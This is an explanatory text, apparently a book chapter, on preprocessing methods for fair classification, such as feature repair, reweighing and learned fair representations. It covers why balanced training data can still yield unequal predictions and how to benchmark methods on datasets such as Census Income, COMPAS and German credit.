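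Feldman and colleagues ran the test on original and repaired versions of three datasets and compared the results with the selection rates of three kinds of classifier. When a dataset passed the test, the classifiers' selection-rate ratios were almost always at least 0.8. The few exceptions were very close to the threshold, probably because of error in estimating the selection rate.

### What full repair did to accuracy

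The same three datasets provide evidence of how much repair reduces accuracy. The first covers 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, with race as the protected attribute. The second is German credit, with applicants split into young and old at age 25. The third is Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute.

Feldman and colleagues increased the degree of repair, λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured utility, which they define as 1 minus the balanced error rate. All three datasets started with disparate impact ratios below 0.8, and repair raised all three above that threshold. Some partial repairs overshot, making the classifier favour the previously disadvantaged group.

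On Census Income, full repair lowered utility from about 74% to 72%. On German credit, it lowered utility from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Feldman and colleagues suspect the datasets explain the difference, because other fairness methods also lost a lot of accuracy on German credit. The German credit test set had only about 330 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of 22 points is too large to be noise.

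The small loss on Census Income doesn't include any accuracy lost by dropping features. The repair works only on features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped all the others before measuring anything. The dropped features include occupation and marital status, which help predict income and also differ between men and women. The 74% is therefore the utility of a classifier trained without some of the most informative features.

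The firefighter data can't show whether repair makes promotions better or worse, because they don't include job performance. Feldman and colleagues instead treated everyone who originally scored at least 70% on the exam as correctly promoted, so any change to who passes counts as an error.

Feldman and colleagues also repaired the Census Income data for race and sex together, treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race or sex alone, rather than their sum. They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, since some of the four groups would have few members in a smaller one.

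In *The more the merrier*, a study of credit scoring, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) write that full repair greatly compromises a classifier's ability to predict, and they present partial repair as the remedy.

Another limitation is that Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's group even when no single feature does. Suppose half of each group has a driving licence and half speaks a second language. In group A the same people have both, and in group B nobody has both. Each feature is already balanced between the groups, so the repair changes nothing, yet the two together identify everyone's group.

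### Limiting the change to each person

*Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) treats preprocessing as an optimisation problem that limits how much any one person's record can change, which feature repair doesn't do. The aim is to find a random transformation that uses a person's group, features and label to produce new features and a new label, while leaving the group unchanged.

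Among the possible transformations, they choose the one that

- minimises the difference between the overall distribution of features and labels before and after,
- keeps |P(new label | one group) / P(new label | another group) − 1| at or below ε, for every pair of groups and both labels, and
- keeps the expected distortion of every person's record at or below a limit c, which can differ from person to person.

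The first item is an objective, and the other two are constraints. For favourable labels, ε = 0.25 corresponds to the four-fifths rule, because inverting a ratio of 0.8 gives 1.25.

The user defines distortion by assigning a penalty to each possible change. For Census Income, Calmon and colleagues allowed a change from high to low income with a probability of at most 10%, and a change of age by a decade with a probability of at most 5%. They ruled out larger changes in age and any reduction in education.

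Without the distortion limit, the program could replace everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and the groups would have equal rates, but the solution would be useless because a person's new record would have nothing to do with them.

With the limit, there may be no solution. Suppose the employer with 200 applicants allows each label at most a 10% chance of changing. On average, up to six people in group A would move from suitable to unsuitable and up to six in group B from unsuitable to suitable, which could bring the base rates to 54% and 46%. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, which meets the four-fifths rule, but making the rates equal would require raising the limit to at least one in six.

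Calmon and colleagues ran into this on COMPAS. In an earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), they found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. After doubling the distortion limit they could set ε to 0.1, with these results:

| Group | Reoffended, original data | Reoffended, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
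| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The penalties nearly ruled out changing anyone's label to "reoffended", so the program reached the target by lowering the men's reoffending rates. It changed the labels of about a third of the Black men recorded as reoffenders to "did not reoffend". That may be defensible if the records reflect biased policing, but if they are accurate, a classifier trained on the new data will systematically underestimate the risk of reoffending.

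In the published version, Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regression and random forests on transformed data, with ε set to 0.05 and 0.1. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The disparity in the predictions fell close to the chosen ε, and AUC fell too. For logistic regression on COMPAS, all the methods they compared had AUCs between roughly 0.67 and 0.72, so the losses were modest, but the classifiers weren't very accurate even without the transformation.

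Calmon and colleagues' method needs an estimate of how common every combination of group, features and label is. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and many would have few or no records. They used only age and education for Census Income, and age group, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge for COMPAS. Because so few features were left to stand in for sex, deleting sex from the Census Income data reduced the disparity considerably, unlike in Kamiran and Calders's experiment.

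The program must also transform new people's data, and the transformation again depends on their group. Their labels are unknown, so the program averages over the labels they might have. If the organisation can't use the protected attribute at that stage, the guarantee holds only if group membership gives no further information about the new label once the new features are known. This condition makes the optimisation much harder, because a solver can then get stuck on a solution that is not the best one.

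### Learning a new representation

In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues replace all of a person's original features with how closely the person resembles each of a small number of prototypes. These prototypes are artificial people whose features the program learns. The closer the resemblance, the higher the person's probability of assignment to that prototype. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and the person's predicted chance of a favourable label is the average of these scores, weighted by the assignment probabilities.

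The program chooses the prototypes and their scores to minimise

A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y.

The three losses measure different failures:

- L_z is large when the groups have different average probabilities of assignment to the prototypes.
- L_x is large when the prototypes are a poor description of people's original features.
- L_y is large when the predictions don't match the labels.

The weights A_z, A_x and A_y set the balance between them. Calmon and colleagues used this method for comparison, with the recommended values of 50, 0.01 and 1.

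Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the representation, so that companies could train whatever classifiers they liked on it without having to think about fairness. Companies could also use the same representation to predict other outcomes. The program learns how much each feature matters separately for each group, since good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community and excellence in sport might predict it in another. As with feature repair, someone therefore has to know a new person's group before the method can be applied to them.

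If L_z is zero, the average prediction is the same in both groups, but selection rates can still differ because they depend on how many people are above a cut-off. Suppose there are two prototypes with scores of 0 and 0.8. Everyone in one group has a 50% probability of being assigned to each, so they all get a prediction of 0.4. In the other group, half the people are assigned entirely to the first prototype and half entirely to the second, so half get 0 and half get 0.8. Both groups average 0.4, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

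A large A_z can also destroy information. The easiest way to make L_z zero is to give everyone the same assignment probabilities. The representation then contains no information about anyone's group or suitability, so everyone gets the same prediction. L_x and L_y penalize this, but they count for less as A_z grows. Information from features that indicate both group and suitability is lost first.

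Zhao and Gordon measured this on Census Income with a later type of fair representation, based on neural networks. One network learns to predict income, while another (the adversary) learns to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation. The first network is also trained to make the adversary's predictions fail. The weight on this second goal plays much the same role as A_z.

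| Weight on defeating the adversary | Error rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.4. A classifier that labels everyone a low earner would have an error rate of about 24.6% on these data, so the strongest setting eliminated half of the network's improvement over that baseline.

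Zhao and Gordon's lower bound accounts for little of that last loss. With a base-rate gap of 19.7 points, the bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates rises from 16.5% at a weight of 5 to 16.9% at a weight of 50, while the actual sum rose from 29.5% to 36.0%. Nearly all of the extra error was therefore avoidable at that level of fairness, and an organisation that tried only the strongest setting would greatly overestimate how much accuracy it must lose to close the gap.

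Zhao and Gordon also proved that a fair representation brings the groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rule is almost the same for both groups and the labels contain little noise. In the experiment, the difference between the error rates only fell from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the strongest setting. They attribute this to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules.

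Researchers have since proposed many other fair representations. One family, which *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) reviews and extends, compresses the features into fewer new ones while limiting what the new ones reveal about the group. For example, a method by Olfat and Aswani keeps as much of the original information as possible while limiting how much the groups differ in their averages and in how their features vary together. The limit on how features vary together addresses the problem with the driving licences and second languages, which methods that repair one feature at a time cannot detect.

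## Checking that the classifier inherited the balance

An organisation that has balanced its training data still has to check the predictions. Kamiran and Calders argued only that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is "likely" to discriminate less. Discrimination did fall in their experiments, but it doesn't fall at all in the 200-applicant example.

### Balanced data, unchanged predictions

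With the reweighing weights of 0.83 and 1.25, suitable applicants have half of the weight in each group, so the labels have no parity gap. But the learning algorithm has to find a rule based on degrees, and the totals for people with and without degrees hardly change:

| Degree | Suitable before | Unsuitable before | Suitable after | Unsuitable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 72 | 18 | 70 | 20 |
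| No | 28 | 82 | 30 | 80 |

The most accurate rule is still to select everyone with a degree. On the real records, it still has an accuracy of 77% and a disparate impact ratio of 0.5.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, give a formula that shows where the remaining gap comes from:

parity gap in predictions = parity gap in labels + error bias.

A group's net error is the share of its members that the classifier wrongly selects minus the share it wrongly rejects. The error bias is group A's net error minus group B's. This formula holds because a group's selection rate is its base rate plus its net error.

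On the original records, the degree rule wrongly selects 12% of group A and wrongly rejects another 12%. For group B, it wrongly selects 6% and wrongly rejects 16%. The error bias is 10 points and the gap in the labels is 20, so the rule has a 30-point gap on real applicants. In the weighted data, the labels have no gap but the error bias is 20 points, so the rule still has a 20-point gap on the data that reweighing balanced.

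### Why the gap remains

Reweighing makes the labels independent of group, but the features can still differ between groups. In the weighted data, 55% of group A and 35% of group B have a degree, so a rule based on degrees selects the groups at different rates. A group-blind classifier could close the gap only by relying less on degrees, and the weighted totals do not lead the algorithm to do that. With more features available, it might have switched to ones less closely related to group.

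Sometimes the scores do change, but not by enough to cross the threshold. Suppose the classifier can use group membership, and its score is the share of similar people in the training data who are suitable:

| Group | Degree | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 73% |
| A | No | 30% | 22% |
| B | Yes | 80% | 86% |
| B | No | 23% | 31% |

Among the real applicants, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 20 points to about 5. But no score crosses 50%, so the classifier selects the same people as before. Calmon and colleagues argue that their control over the data extends to a model that reproduces the probabilities in the transformed data. That argument doesn't cover a yes-or-no decision, because the decision discards most of the information in those probabilities.

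New applicants also follow the original distribution, however the organisation changed its training data. In the weighted data, 55% of group A and 35% of group B have a degree, so the degree rule produces a gap of 20 points. Among real applicants, the figures are 60% and 30%, so the gap in practice is 30 points.

Zhang and colleagues built a causal model from Census Income, with every feature reduced to two values, and used it to generate artificial training sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 records. The parity gap in the population was 13 points. Massaging removed almost all of the gap from the training labels, but decision trees trained on those labels still had a gap of 6 to 7 points. Flipping some predictions at random to reduce the error bias reduced the gap to about 1.5 points. With feature repair instead of massaging, the gap was still 9 to 11 points after the same flipping.

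Zhang and colleagues conclude that preprocessing should change only the labels, because the features in the training data then still match those of new people. This is a little unfair to feature repair, which Feldman and colleagues designed to change new people's features too. Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to unrepaired features, so their result is better evidence of what goes wrong when an organisation repairs only the training data.

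Even for methods that change only labels, the guarantee includes a margin for sampling error, which can be very large when there are few records. If the algorithm chooses among only four possible rules, a guarantee with 95% certainty needs a margin of about 2.6 points for the 48,842 records in Census Income, but 38 points for 200 applicants.

Finally, the learning algorithm may be too stable to respond to small changes in the training data. When Kamiran and Calders trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on massaged data, the parity gap rose as they increased the number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Suppose massaging raises the share of favourable labels among people similar to an applicant from 20% to 30%. With one neighbour, the applicant's chance of selection also rises from 20% to 30%. With 19 neighbours, selection requires at least ten favourable labels, so the chance rises only from about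 0.2% to 3%.

For people close to the threshold, the effect is the opposite. With 19 neighbours, a rise in the share from 45% to 55% doubles the applicant's chance of selection, from 33% to 67%. Stability therefore matters most when the people whose predictions need to change are far from the threshold. Stability also explains only a small part of the disparity on Census Income, where the gap after massaging never exceeded 4 points in this experiment, compared with almost 18 points for seven neighbours without preprocessing.

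### Weights that fade in large models

Weights make some mistakes count more than others, but a large neural network can often classify every training record correctly, which leaves no mistakes to weight.

The weights still affect the early stages of training. For a record that the network classifies correctly, the usual loss is roughly e^(−s × m), where m is the record's distance from the decision boundary and s is a scale that keeps growing during training. Giving the record a weight of w has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s:

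w × e^(−s × m) = e^(−s × (m − ln(w)/s)).

In the 200-applicant example, the larger weight is 1.5 times the smaller one, and ln(1.5) is about 0.4. The larger weight therefore moves a record by 0.4 when s is 1, but by only 0.004 when s is 100. With enough training, the boundary depends almost entirely on the records' positions rather than their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed, compared with 78% of networks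 that differed only in their random starting point.

The effect of the weights faded even when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the network could memorise those too. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps s from growing indefinitely, restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing images from one class changed the predictions noticeably, so resampling may work where reweighing fails.

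The effect of weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas people usually train BERT for three or four. Weights may therefore still work if training stops early.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied a problem closer to reweighing. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. They divided the photographs by hair colour and sex and gave the four cells equal total weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst cell. Large networks made no errors in training but misclassified over 60% of the worst cell in the test data. The large networks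 had apparently memorised the blond men in the training data and learned a rule that worked for everyone else.

Shrinking the larger cells worked much better. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst cell. These experiments measured errors rather than selection rates, but they show that a network can fit a weighted dataset perfectly and still perform poorly on the people whose weights were increased.

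Later work has mostly explained the fading. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analysed it mathematically. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the theory suggests that when training stops after a limited number of steps, weights can still help by affecting the distance between the records and the boundary, and by making the training data more like the data the model will face.

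Fading is less of a concern for simple tables. In the 200-applicant example, applicants with identical features have different labels, so no model can fit every record, however large it is. The weights fail in this example because they are too small to change the best rule.

### Measuring the data and the predictions

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, introduce FairPrep, a program that measures fairness once in the processed data and again after training. The table gives the disparate impact ratio of the labels in the data, before any training:

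| Method | Census Income | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Reweighing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Feature repair | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Optimised preprocessing | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.601 | 0.786 | 1.000 |

Reweighing scores 1.000 everywhere because its formula guarantees it, so the score can confirm that the program calculated the weights correctly but can't be used to judge the classifier. The perfect score for learned fair representations on German credit is misleading. The method gave all 1,000 people a favourable label, which makes the rates equal but means a classifier can't learn to tell people apart from those labels. On COMPAS, the same method instead reduced the share of favourable labels from 53% to 3%.

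Feature repair scores exactly the same as no preprocessing, and Oldfield and colleagues conclude that it has limited impact on its own. That doesn't follow. The ratio depends only on labels and groups, and feature repair changes neither, so its score would be the same however well it worked. In the 200-applicant example, the ratio in the labels is a poor guide to the ratio in the predictions:

| Method | Ratio in the labels | Ratio in the predictions |
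|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Reweighing | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Massaging | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full feature repair | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The only method that equalises the predictions is the one that appears to do nothing to the data. (The last row assumes that the employer also repairs new applicants' features.)

For the second stage, Oldfield and colleagues tested logistic regression on Census Income with and without reweighing, at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Reweighing generally brought the groups' selection rates closer together across the range, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same. The difference in error rates still fluctuated with the threshold. These results suggest that reweighing can make a trained classifier's selection rates more equal, but they cover only one dataset and one learner, and they don't include feature repair.

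### Preprocessing for a particular prediction task

If the features were independent of group, any classifier that used only those features would select every group at the same rate. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue that this condition is stricter than necessary, because only the predictions need to be independent of group. If applicants' records listed a hobby that was common in group A but unrelated to suitability, a method that balances all the features would have to alter it, even though a good classifier would ignore it.

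Their method trains two neural networks together. One transforms the data, and the other learns to predict the label from the transformed data. The transforming network minimises

prediction error + λ × dependence between predictions and group,

subject to limits on how much it can change the features and labels. The predicting network minimises only its own error. This matters because the people who later receive the data will probably train their models for accuracy alone. The transformation therefore has to produce data on which an accurate model is also a fair one.

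Those later models may differ from the one used to build the transformation. Sohn and colleagues prove that a later model will also become fairer if the improvement in the original model is large enough. The improvement needed is greater when

- the original model was more unfair than the later one to begin with,
- either model predicts the transformed labels poorly, or
- the transformation can change the data a lot and λ is small.

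The proof assumes that the original model is flexible enough to imitate the later one, and that small changes in the features cause only limited changes in the later model's output. Decision-tree models can break the second assumption. In the experiments, fairness and accuracy were generally more consistent across later models when Sohn and colleagues left out gradient boosting, which combines many trees.

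They trained five kinds of model on preprocessed data from Census Income and two other census datasets. Their method generally gave a slightly better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the other preprocessing methods, but methods that build fairness into training did slightly better than theirs. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse with the other four models, so a good result with one kind of model is weak evidence that a method will work with another.

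An experiment with celebrity photographs shows this most clearly. Sohn and colleagues compared their method with one that fits the transformation to a single network and never retrains it. The later model was a network with half as many filters. The table shows a measure of how far each classifier of blond hair was from equalised odds, where 0 means equal error rates for men and women:

| Classifier | Untransformed data | Fitted to a fixed network | Task-tailored |
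|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Later network | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The rival method did better on the network it was built for but didn't help the later network. The task-tailored method cut the later network's disparity by about two thirds and lowered its AUC only from 0.981 to 0.973.

The method takes more computation than its rivals. The organisation must also transform new people's features, which requires knowing their group, so the method raises the same legal question as feature repair.

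### Finding the cause

When the predictions are still unbalanced after preprocessing, an organisation can look for the cause in four steps.

1. Measure each group's selection rate and errors on records that played no part in training, with their original labels. If the method changes new people's features, apply the same change to the test records. Scoring against altered labels can be very misleading. When Sohn and colleagues let their method change labels on one dataset, a neural network's AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.804, but the higher figure measures how well the network predicted the altered labels.

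2. Compare the scores before and after preprocessing, and count how many people in each group are near the threshold. If the scores moved but few people crossed it, the threshold is hiding the change. If the scores hardly moved and the model fits every training record, the weights may have faded. A quick test is to train again with much larger weights. If the predictions still don't change, resampling, stronger L2 regularisation or a shorter training run may help.

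3. Run Feldman and colleagues' test, which tries to guess each person's group, on the features that the classifier will actually receive. Reweighing doesn't change new applicants' features, so it can't make the guesser any worse. If the guesser does well, check whether the classifier relies on the same features.

4. Change the strength of the method if there are people near the threshold, and change the method if there aren't. Stronger weights helped on Census Income, where González Zelaya had to go well past equal base rates to equalise the predictions.

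In the 200-applicant example, stronger weights don't help even if the classifier can use group membership. As the employer increases the weight of group B's suitable applicants, nothing changes until they count about 3.4 times as much as the unsuitable ones. The classifier then selects everyone in group B, the ratio jumps from 0.5 to 1.67, and accuracy falls to 58%. Full feature repair, where the law allows it, equalises the rates and keeps accuracy at 68.4%.

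## Setting up a comparison of methods

On Census Income, preferential sampling lowered accuracy by 1.75 points and full feature repair lowered it by about two. These figures can't be compared directly because Kamiran and Calders measured plain accuracy, while Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy and had already dropped occupation and marital status from the data. A fair comparison uses the same records, learner and scoring for every method.

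### The order of the steps

1. Split the records at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, put 60% of the records in the first and 20% in each of the others.
2. Fit every step that learns from data on the training set alone. This includes filling in missing values and rescaling features, as well as the fairness method itself.
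3. Train classifiers with a range of settings and choose among them by their results on the validation set.
4. Apply the chosen classifier to the test set once, and score it on the original labels.
5. Repeat with new random splits, using the same splits for every method.
6. Report the spread of the results as well as the average.

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) present a program that enforces most of this order by preventing the user from accessing the test set. They also read the code of an earlier benchmark, from *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018), and found several of the steps missing or out of order. A later program by Oldfield and colleagues is also called FairPrep.

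The benchmark's code handled missing values before splitting the data. If a program fills each gap with an average over all the records, information about the test records leaks into training. That risk was mostly theoretical here, because the benchmark removed incomplete records instead of filling them in. Resampling before splitting is worse, because copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets.

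The code also picked each method's settings by their results on the test set. This gives an unfair advantage to methods with more settings to try, because each setting is another chance to score well by luck. Suppose a method has 20 settings that are all truly 75% accurate, and the test set has 300 people. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 2.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would look nearly five points better than it is. The actual inflation is smaller because every setting is tested on the same people, so the errors overlap.

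Friedler and colleagues tuned the fairness methods but left the underlying classifiers at their default settings. When Schelter and colleagues tuned those classifiers on the German credit data, many combinations of fairness method and classifier became more accurate, and their fairness varied less from split to split. Rescaling the features can matter even more. On the firefighter data, logistic regression was often less than 50% accurate without rescaling, while decision trees did equally well with or without it.

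Dropping incomplete records changes who is in the comparison. In Census Income, the native country is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, and only 14% of the people with incomplete records are high earners, compared with 24% of the rest. Schelter and colleagues filled in the missing values and found that classifiers did better on these records than on the complete ones, which they attributed to the larger share of low earners, who are easier to classify. Keeping the incomplete records did not significantly change the disparate impact ratio, but an organisation still has to make decisions about applicants who leave part of the form blank, so it needs to know how its classifier treats them.

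### Transforming the test features

*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) uses a simpler protocol, with 70% of the records for training, 30% for testing, and ten random seeds. It transforms only the training data, which suits reweighing, resampling and massaging because they don't change new people's records.

Feature repair and learned representations have to transform the test features too, using rules learned from the training set. Feature repair, for example, has to rank a new person's test score among the training records from that person's group.

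The transformation can use a new person's group but must not use their label. In the 200-applicant example, full repair deletes 15 recorded degrees in group A and adds 15 in group B, which gives 68.4% accuracy. A program with access to the labels might delete the degrees of all 12 unsuitable degree holders in group A and three of the suitable ones, and give the 15 new degrees to suitable people in group B. Accuracy would then appear to be 89%, with equal selection rates. The employer could not reproduce this with new applicants, because their suitability is what it is trying to predict.

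### The usual datasets

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, went through 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. They counted 118 uses of Census Income, which most papers call Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used these three and two others, in the following versions:

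| Dataset | Records | Favourable label | Share with it | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | 24.8% | Sex, race |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Did not reoffend | 54.5% | Sex, race |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit | 70.0% | Sex, age |
| Bank | 30,488 | Takes out a term deposit | 12.7% | Age |
| MEPS | 15,830 | High use of medical care | 17.2% | Race |

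Papers report different sizes for the Census Income dataset because researchers prepare it differently. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists 48,842 records before preprocessing and 45,222 afterwards in one common version. Friedler and colleagues started with only the 32,561 records in the training file.

The $50,000 income threshold in Census Income is oddly high. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that the median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and that $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore label nearly all women as low earners and be quite accurate for them. An ordinary logistic regression is 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, compared with 85% overall, even though classifiers often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

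To test how much the income threshold matters, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original census files to include people's actual incomes. They varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and applied three fairness methods at each value. Equalising the selection rates lowered accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. The small accuracy losses that many papers report on Census Income may therefore be partly due to an arbitrary threshold chosen in the 1990s.

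COMPAS has more serious problems. Its labels record new arrests instead of new offences, so they partly reflect where the police patrol. Fabris and colleagues also list clerical errors, redundant features and spurious changes in reoffending rates over time. Researchers have to clean the data themselves and have no standard way to do it, so two papers that report results on COMPAS may have used different data. Fabris and colleagues cite Bao and others, who recommend against using the dataset at all to demonstrate new methods.

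The German credit data describe people who received loans from one bank between 1973 and 1975. The bank had already judged all of them creditworthy, and whoever compiled the data included a disproportionate number who failed to repay. The worst flaw is that the feature combining sex and marital status uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover a person's sex from it. The original documentation implied otherwise, and researchers kept using sex as the protected attribute for years after a correction appeared. This problem doesn't affect results for age.

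Fairness is harder to interpret on the Bank and MEPS datasets. It isn't obvious that a client benefits when a bank predicts that they will take out a deposit. MEPS, a survey of medical spending, measures how much care people used, which may differ from how much they needed.

Ding and colleagues offer replacements in the software package Folktables, which draws on a much larger US census survey. The table gives the size of each task for 2018, the accuracy of predicting the same label for everyone, and the accuracy of gradient boosting.

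| Task | Records | Constant prediction | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In employment | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

On the address task, the classifier is only 2.1 points better than a constant prediction. A fairness method that loses two points there removes almost all of that advantage, although the same loss would look modest on the employment task.

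Each task comes in separate versions for 50 states and Puerto Rico, and for five years. Equalising selection rates on the income task with separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A classifier with equal selection rates in one state could have unequal rates in another. By contrast, the parity gap hardly changed over time when Ding and colleagues trained on data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018. All the data are from the US, so they are weak evidence of how a method would perform elsewhere.

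### Choosing the measures

Only 12.7% of the labels in Bank are favourable, so plain accuracy is misleading. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 150 suitable people in A and 100 in B. An ordinary classifier selects 200 people from A, of whom 110 are suitable, and 120 from B, of whom 70 are suitable. A second classifier rejects nearly everyone. It selects ten people from A and four from B, and 12 of the 14 are suitable.

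| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 82.0% | 8 points | 0.60 |
| Rejects nearly everyone | 88.0% | 52.3% | 0.6 points | 0.40 |
| Rejects everyone | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0 points | undefined |

The second classifier finds only 12 of the 250 suitable people, yet it looks very good on accuracy and the parity gap, because it removes almost the whole gap and loses only 1.5 points of accuracy. Its balanced accuracy shows the failure. The ratio of selection rates ranks it below the first classifier, because a member of group B has 40% of a group A member's chance of selection under the second classifier, down from 60% under the first.

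Friedler and colleagues compared many measures across several methods and found two main clusters of measures that usually moved together. The gap and the ratio formed one cluster, and measures based on each group's errors formed the other, which was also correlated with accuracy. They recommend reporting error rates for each class and either the ratio or the gap. When a classifier selects few people, reporting both groups' selection rates is safer because readers can calculate the ratio and the gap from them.

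The sign of the gap also matters. Chen and colleagues use absolute values, so a method that overshoots and favours the other group by five points scores the same as one that falls five points short. Signed values, however, can cancel out when averaged. If a method leaves a gap of 5 points on half of the splits and −5 on the other half, the average is zero even though every split still has a gap.

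### Baselines

The untouched classifier is the obvious baseline, since it shows how much of the gap a method closed and how much accuracy it lost. A constant prediction shows how much accuracy there was to lose. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connects the two by replacing a random 10% of the untouched classifier's predictions with the most common label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. This is a crude way to close the gap, because it discards the classifier's predictions for more and more people, and any reasonable method should do better.

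In the 200-applicant example, the two labels are equally common, so either can serve as the replacement. These are the expected results for the degree rule:

| Predictions replaced | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 77.0% |
| 20% | 24 points | 71.6% |
| 50% | 15 points | 63.5% |
| 100% | 0 points | 50.0% |

The results for random replacement lie on a straight line, with each one-point reduction in the gap lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. Half repair of the degree feature leaves a gap of 15 points with an accuracy of 72.7%, which is 9.2 points above the line. A method that left a gap of 20 points with an accuracy of 66% would remove a third of the gap, but it would be worse than random replacement, which has an accuracy of 68% at the same gap.

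Fairea sorts results into five regions. A method can improve both accuracy and fairness, worsen both, or gain accuracy but lose fairness. If it gains fairness but loses accuracy, the trade-off is good above the line and poor below it. Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods this way. In 34% of cases the method worsened both measures, and in another 15% the trade-off was below the line.

Passing the test isn't much of an achievement, though. With Kamiran and Calders's decision tree on Census Income, preferential sampling reached a gap of 3.32 points with an accuracy of 84.3%, six points above Fairea's line, which is at 78.3% for that gap. But reversing decisions at random within a group, as in Kamiran and Calders's estimate, would give about 82.9%. A method could therefore be four points above Fairea's line and still do worse than random reversals that take group into account.

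The result of the comparison also depends on how performance is measured. In the race comparison by Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues, resampling Census Income to equal cells lowered accuracy by five points and the gap by only one, which puts it well below the line. But it raised balanced accuracy, so by that measure it improved both performance and fairness. The line makes no sense for some measures. Chen and colleagues note that replacing predictions with the majority label can raise the share of majority-class cases that a classifier gets right, so they use Fairea only with measures that cover both classes.

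### How much the results vary

Friedler and colleagues ran every method on ten random splits of each dataset, with two thirds of the records for training. The results for a single method often varied widely between splits, so a comparison based on only one split could be misleading. When they corrected Census Income for sex, one method had perhaps the best average balance of fairness and accuracy, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that they hesitated to recommend it.

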